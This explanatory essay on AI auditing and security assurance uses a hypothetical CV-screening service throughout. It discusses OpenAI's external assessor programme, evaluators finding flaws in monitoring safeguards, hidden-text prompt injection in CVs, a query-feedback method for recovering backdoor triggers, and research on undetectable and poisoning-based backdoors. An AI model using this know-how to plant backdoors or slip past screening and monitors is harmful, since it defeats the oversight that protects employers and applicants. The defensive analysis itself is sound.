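Critics quickly pointed out that employees do not work under such conditions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be truly independent if the company has the final say over much of its scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's staff messaging tool. She thinks employees help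 outsiders find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. This is a fair answer for a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge. Under the terms he describes, a six-person Apollo team will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms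 it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

This last term gives readers some protection, because they would learn something from a refusal. Apollo's assessment matches AAL-2 in length. But AAL-2 also calls for interviews with staff from safety, security, policy and product teams, and OpenAI controls the list of interviewees, which makes it harder to find the person who knows about a problem.

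Embedded work can find vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several new ones during a separate pilot at OpenAI that summer. It adds that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The four new assessments concentrate on how models behave and whether safeguards catch misbehaviour. They are therefore unlikely to cover the file-loading library or passwords of a company that builds a CV-screening service on an OpenAI model.

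### Reasons for restricting access, and safeguards

Developers most fear the theft of a model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards around it. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model returns can let an evaluator work out details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and a dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes up the time of staff who may be busy preparing a release.

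Tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. The attack on Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's own testing, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented it. Both companies and auditors need to test capable agents in environments from which the agents cannot reach real systems.

Casper and colleagues believe that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that companies already accept from ordinary practices. As a technical safeguard, auditors can send their programs to the developer's servers and receive only the results, so the weights never leave. The developer still has to check which results it returns. If an auditor learns that a neuron's activation is 2 and that its product with a certain weight is 6, the auditor can work out that the weight is 3, and enough such results would reveal the model. A developer could also give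 auditors a mock model and mock data to develop their tests, then run those tests on the real model and data. For the CV-screening service, the mock data could be invented applications.

Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer chip that let two parties run a calculation without showing each other their data. In an audit, the developer keeps its model private and the auditor keeps its tests private, so the developer can't prepare for them. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that no customer was using.

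Auditors who need unrestricted access can work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts can require auditors to keep what they learn confidential, and laws can penalise those who misuse it, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

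These safeguards answer most of the objection about theft. They work less well for trade secrets, because a company can label almost anything a secret, as OpenAI did with its draft paper on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest having a third party settle disputes over particular requests. Unless refusals count against it, a company with something to hide does best by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should count a refusal without a good reason against the company, as financial auditors do.

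### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Uninvited researchers have the least access and face the greatest risk of retaliation. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a research group that abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta, which owns the site. A company can stop such work without winning a lawsuit if the researchers cannot afford to defend against one.

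A safe harbour promised in a company's disclosure policy binds only that company, and anyone who tests the CV-screening service might come across data that belongs to employers and applicants.

Brundage and colleagues want both developers and lawmakers to create targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would depend on following established good practice, and they want to avoid a liability gap that would let somebody who causes real damage escape responsibility. But good practice for testing AI systems is still unsettled, so a researcher could not be sure in advance of qualifying. A useful safe harbour would have to state whether researchers may log in with a guessed password and download records, as Carroll and Curry did at McHire, and how many records are enough.

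## Why an explanation or a clean audit is not security assurance

Suppose an auditor of the CV-screening service had the model's weights, the training data, plenty of time and protection from lawsuits, all of which companies tend to withhold. Even if she found nothing wrong, an employer could not conclude that applicants are unable to cheat the service. Better access would improve her evidence, but that conclusion would also have to hold for CVs that nobody has seen yet.

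### Three claims about the same system

Security assurance is justified confidence that a system resists the attackers in a stated threat model. To compare it with an explanation and an audit, let f be the CV-screening service and A the set of all CVs an applicant could submit. Let H be the harm the company wants to prevent, which is an applicant winning an interview through hidden text.

| | General form | Example |
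|---|---|---|
| Explanation | f gave this output for the input x because of certain features of x | This CV scored 48 mainly because of five years' experience and a six-month gap |
| Audit | None of the inputs x1, x2, …, xn that the auditor tried caused H | Hidden text won no interviews in 300 trials |
| Assurance | For every x in A, f(x) does not cause H | No CV that an applicant could submit will win an interview through hidden text |

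Neither of the first two claims implies the third. Suppose one service has passed the audit, and a second differs from it only on one CV in A, which the auditor did not try and which causes H in the second service. Both services give the same audit results. They also give the same explanations for the CVs people have asked about, provided that none of those is a slight variation on the exception. But the third claim is false for the second service and may be true for the first, and the company cannot tell from the audit and the explanations which service it owns. A model with a backdoor is a real example of the second service.

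Nobody can close this gap by checking every CV in A, because there are far too many. The same limit applies to any audit that tests examples, including one meant to uncover vulnerabilities, which Cen and Alur list as one of five purposes of audits. But a single CV that causes H would disprove the third claim.

### How many tests are enough

An auditor who can't check every input can try to show that failures are rare. If hidden text works with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so an auditor who sees no successes in 300 random trials can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a success.

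A 1% success rate is low for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

The number 300 appears in both calculations because they use the same formula. After any number of clean trials, the auditor cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of getting through in the same number of attempts. Auditors therefore have to run many more trials than the attacker will. To keep the overall risk from 100 attempts to about 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be 0.01%, and the company's auditor would need 30,000 clean trials to support that claim.

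Real attempts are not fully independent. A filter that detects one hidden instruction may also detect the next hundred, and the 63% would then be too high. Limiting each applicant to one CV per post would also help, although applicants could share what they had learned.

A more serious problem is that these calculations assume attackers choose inputs the way the auditor does, at random from the same source. Suppose hidden text works only if it consists of ten particular words in order, each from a list of 1,000. A random guess has a 1 in 10^30 chance of being right, so an auditor sampling at random would almost certainly never find the sequence. But suppose the service returns a detailed score that rises a little with each correct word. An attacker can then try all 1,000 options for the first word, keep the best, and move on to the second, finding the whole sequence in at most 10,000 queries.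 Real models rarely give feedback this clear, but many give some. A customer who sees detailed scores, or an applicant with a copy of the model, is therefore more dangerous than an applicant who learns only whether they got an interview.

Auditors can search in the same way, and this usually gives better evidence than random sampling. But the 3/n shortcut no longer applies, because 300 failed searches are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. The attack success rates in system cards have the same limitation.

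### What certified robustness proves

In certified robustness, researchers prove a statement about every input within a fixed distance of one particular input. For example, a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign might guarantee that the classifier's answer will stay the same for any change to the picture below a certain total size.

Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain such certificates. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn the vote. The certified distance is

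r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, a is a cautiously low estimate of the winner's share of the vote, and b is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on the normal curve. Because a and b are estimates from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

For a small colour picture with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.25, and shares of 90% and 10%, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified limit r is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker spreads the changes evenly, the certificate covers changes of up to about 0.006 in each value, or one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A sticker that covers 8 by 8 pixels and changes each of their values by 0.5 has a distance of 6.9,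 more than twenty times the certified limit, so the certificate offers no protection against it.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered the picture, the program may certify the wrong answer. A classifier that gave the same answer to everything would earn a certificate for every input. Rotating or shifting a picture can also put it a large measured distance from the original, even though it looks almost unchanged. Most certificates do not address backdoors or model theft.

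Certificates can even help attackers by showing them where not to look for a successful alteration. Cullen and colleagues want only people with trusted access to see the certificates. They also fear that companies will neglect other protections because of the word "guarantee". They conclude that today's certificates may provide more security theatre than security.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification by arguing that a model in a security-critical role should at least withstand small changes, and that a proof ends the cycle in which researchers break each defence and then propose another. Both arguments are reasonable. A certificate is excellent evidence about small alterations, and a model that fails even this test is a poor choice for a road-sign detector. However, it is dangerous to apply the certificate to a different threat model.

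Certificates of this kind would be of little use to the CV-screening service, even if someone adapted them to text. They protect an honest original against slight tampering, but a dishonest applicant writes the whole CV and can make it as different from an honest one as they like.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of backdoor that nobody else can detect with a realistic amount of computing power. For certain simple training methods, this holds even if an inspector has the complete model and its training data. The proof does not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial language model.

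The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications it has kept back. But random checks will miss behaviour that occurs only on very rare inputs, and the firm could have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

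Goldwasser and colleagues also see an obstacle to certified robustness. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor through a training method that normally produces robust models, the backdoored model looks just like a robust one, although a slight change to any input can make it fail. An efficient way to certify the robust models would distinguish the two and reveal the backdoor, so none can exist for that training method.

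The company can still reduce the risk without detecting a backdoor. It can verify the training itself, including the random numbers used. This suits a bank that specifies the method and only rents computing power, but it works less well if the firm doing the training also supplies the expertise. Training the delivered model a little further might disrupt a backdoor, though some survive this. Adding random noise to each input can also help, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

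A newer result is more encouraging about the backdoor in the CV-screening service, which came from poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on training examples, for instance by marking every CV with a secret pattern as "hire". Because the model has to learn the attacker's hidden rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy rule, and neither did better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

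This does not help the company discover that its model has a backdoor. The defender in the proof already has correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger, and Kaneko accepts that full access to the model does not supply them. The company would probably get such examples only by investigating an attack. It could then work out the whole rule instead of blocking one trigger phrase at a time.

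### An assurance case for the CV-screening service

If testing cannot establish a claim about every input, a company needs other grounds for that claim. An assurance case states the claim, the argument for it, and the evidence behind the argument, so a critic can challenge each part separately.

The threat model is an applicant who can submit one file per job, has read everything public about the service, and has no inside help or copy of the model. The company wants to claim that this applicant cannot use the file to read or change other people's records, and that hidden text in it will rarely win an interview.

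| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model cannot reveal or change other applicants' records | The software gives the model one CV at a time and accepts only scores in return | Design documents, a code review, tests of the model's permissions | An update that lets the model use tools or compare CVs |
| 2. A malicious file cannot take over the software that opens it | The file-loading library has no known flaw and runs separately from the records | A parts list checked against the CVE catalogue, a penetration test | A new CVE, or a change of library |
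| 3. Hidden text rarely wins an interview | The software removes text that people cannot see, and a recruiter reads each CV before inviting anyone | Attack success rates from testers who adapt their methods, explanations of suspiciously high scores | A model update, a new way of hiding text, or an applicant with a copy of the model |
| 4. No applicant can trigger a backdoor from poisoned data | Few people could edit the past hiring decisions, and the company checked every change | Records of the data's origin, access logs, a search for doctored examples | An unrecorded change, or a backdoor in the model the company started from |

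Claim 1 has the strongest support because its argument covers every possible CV without anyone having to test each one. A CV may make the model produce any text, but the software discards everything except the scores. Documentation describes this restriction, and a code review and tests confirm it exists. A universal claim about a language model is usually easier to defend if it concerns what the surrounding software allows the model to do.

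Claim 3 is about a rate because nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model never follows hidden instructions. Explanations provide limited evidence for this claim. If they show that the best-scoring CVs in a test scored well because of visible qualifications, they support the claim for those CVs. Anything odd in the explanations gives testers something to try next.

The case also exposes problems before anyone attacks. Claim 2 is currently false because the service's library has a known flaw, which checking the parts list would reveal. But the table omits the login page. An applicant could guess the administrator's weak password and read every CV even if all four claims were true. An assurance case covers only the attack routes its authors list, so it needs a reviewer whose job is to look for missing ones.

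If the company replaces its language model with a newer version, the attack success rates and explanations behind claim 3 will describe the old model. That claim will lose most of its support, even if the new model is better on average. Claim 4 will need evidence about the new model's origins. Claims 1 and 2 will keep their support if the software around the model is unchanged. A supplier that hosts the model could update it without much notice, so the company may not even know that it has to repeat the work.

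Brundage and colleagues, whose AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit can support, want every audit finding to come with stated assumptions and conditions, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend a new review after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks on the parts that change fastest. The last column of the table gives a simple version of such conditions. It would have been useful to Paradox's customers, who had only a general announcement that the company had completed its audits.

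### How explanations direct the search

Defenders of explanations can reply that they never meant explanations to prove security. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something an attacker can control, testers have a promising place to start, and one successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that the system is secure.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose there are 40 ways to manipulate a CV, one of which works, and testers have time to try ten. If they choose at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If an explanation correctly narrows the list to 12, their chance rises to 83%. If the working method is not among the 12, their chance falls to zero. Following the explanation therefore improves their chances only if its list includes the working method more than 30% of the time, which is how often a random list of 12 would include it.

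An explanation tool therefore only has to do better than chance to be useful in a search. The best tools in the planted-backdoor tests did, although they helped people identify the trigger less than half the time. A company that treated finding nothing with these tools as evidence of safety would have missed most of the backdoors. Testers should keep some of their time for methods that the explanation did not suggest, in case it is wrong.

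For a very simple model, an explanation can prove a claim about every input. Suppose the earlier scoring formula, which added 3 points for each mention of "team player", counted only the first mention. Anyone who read the formula could see that the phrase adds at most 3 points to any CV, so an applicant with 46 points could not reach the pass mark of 50 by adding it. This works because the formula describes the model completely. Explanations of a large neural network leave most of it out, and an attacker may exploit the parts they omit.

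### Transparency and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

EU law treats transparency and security as separate duties for high-risk AI systems. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a provider to make a system transparent enough for the businesses that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include the level of cybersecurity it has tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The article lists information that helps explain the system's output as a separate item.

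Article 13 therefore requires providers to report on security, while Article 15 requires them to make the system secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use poisoned data or components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

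If the CV-screening company wrote clear instructions and explained every score, it could meet much of Article 13 and still fail Article 15 because of its flawed library. A well-protected service could also fail Article 13 if no recruiter understood its instructions.

Article 15 resembles a universal claim, because it requires resilience against attempts to exploit vulnerabilities, not just the attempts somebody has tested. But it also says that technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves providers and authorities to decide which attackers a system must resist. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. There is still time to clarify them, since according to *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they apply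 from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, which include software for filtering job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

In the US framework, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also lists "secure and resilient", "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as three separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It adds that developers have to balance the characteristics according to how they use the system. If explaining a system automatically made it secure, developers would have no trade-off to make between explainability and security.

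### What security standards ask for

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products that long predates the current concern with AI. According to *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024), the standard sets common requirements for a product's security functions and for the work evaluators do to check them. Their evaluation establishes a level of confidence that the product meets the requirements. ISO/IEC (2022), which publish the criteria internationally, describe the standard's evaluation assurance levels as ready-made packages of such checks.

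The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators test only up to a stated attack potential, which is roughly the skill, time and resources an attacker would need. If they notice a possible vulnerability that only a stronger attacker could exploit, they classify it as residual and need not test it. They also tend to disregard attacks far beyond the stated level. A certificate can therefore be valid for a product with known weaknesses, and a customer who expects stronger attackers needs a more demanding evaluation.

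This is close to the assurance claim with set A specified, and a buyer could use it to compare products. It is harder to apply to a language model. Evaluators can estimate how much skill it takes to break into a smart card, but a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find may take a novice one minute to copy.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, contains 13 principles that run from design to disposal, and distinguishes what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do.

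| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks, including when a setting changes | Review threat models regularly and cover poisoning and attacks on training data |
| Documentation | Keep an audit trail of the system's design, and record where public training data came from | Include guardrails, limitations and possible failures, and log changes to the system's instructions |
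| Testing | Test every released model and system as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers with relevant skills, and test again after a major update |
| Outside reports | Publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities | |
| Explanations | | Make outputs easy for the responsible people to assess, for example by making them explainable |

ETSI mentions explainable outputs only under the principle on human responsibility, and doesn't list them among the security tests. Documentation has a larger role, partly because ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all. A record of which web page each item came from, and when, then lets them check whether they used the poisoned data.

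The right-hand column is the weakest part of the standard. A company can comply without hiring independent testers, and can argue that it had good reasons not to retest after an update, although updates most often invalidate earlier results. ETSI (2026) has since partly addressed this problem with a specification for automated, ongoing assessment, saying that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing. Continuous checks should catch an outdated library or a test that nobody has repeated, but they do not extend the tests to attacks that nobody has thought of.

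ETSI's standard acknowledges that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with controls. If developers identify a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the organisations that run the system, and those organisations must tell the users. The CV-screening company would have to warn employers that hidden text may still affect the ranking, and the employers would have to tell their recruiters.
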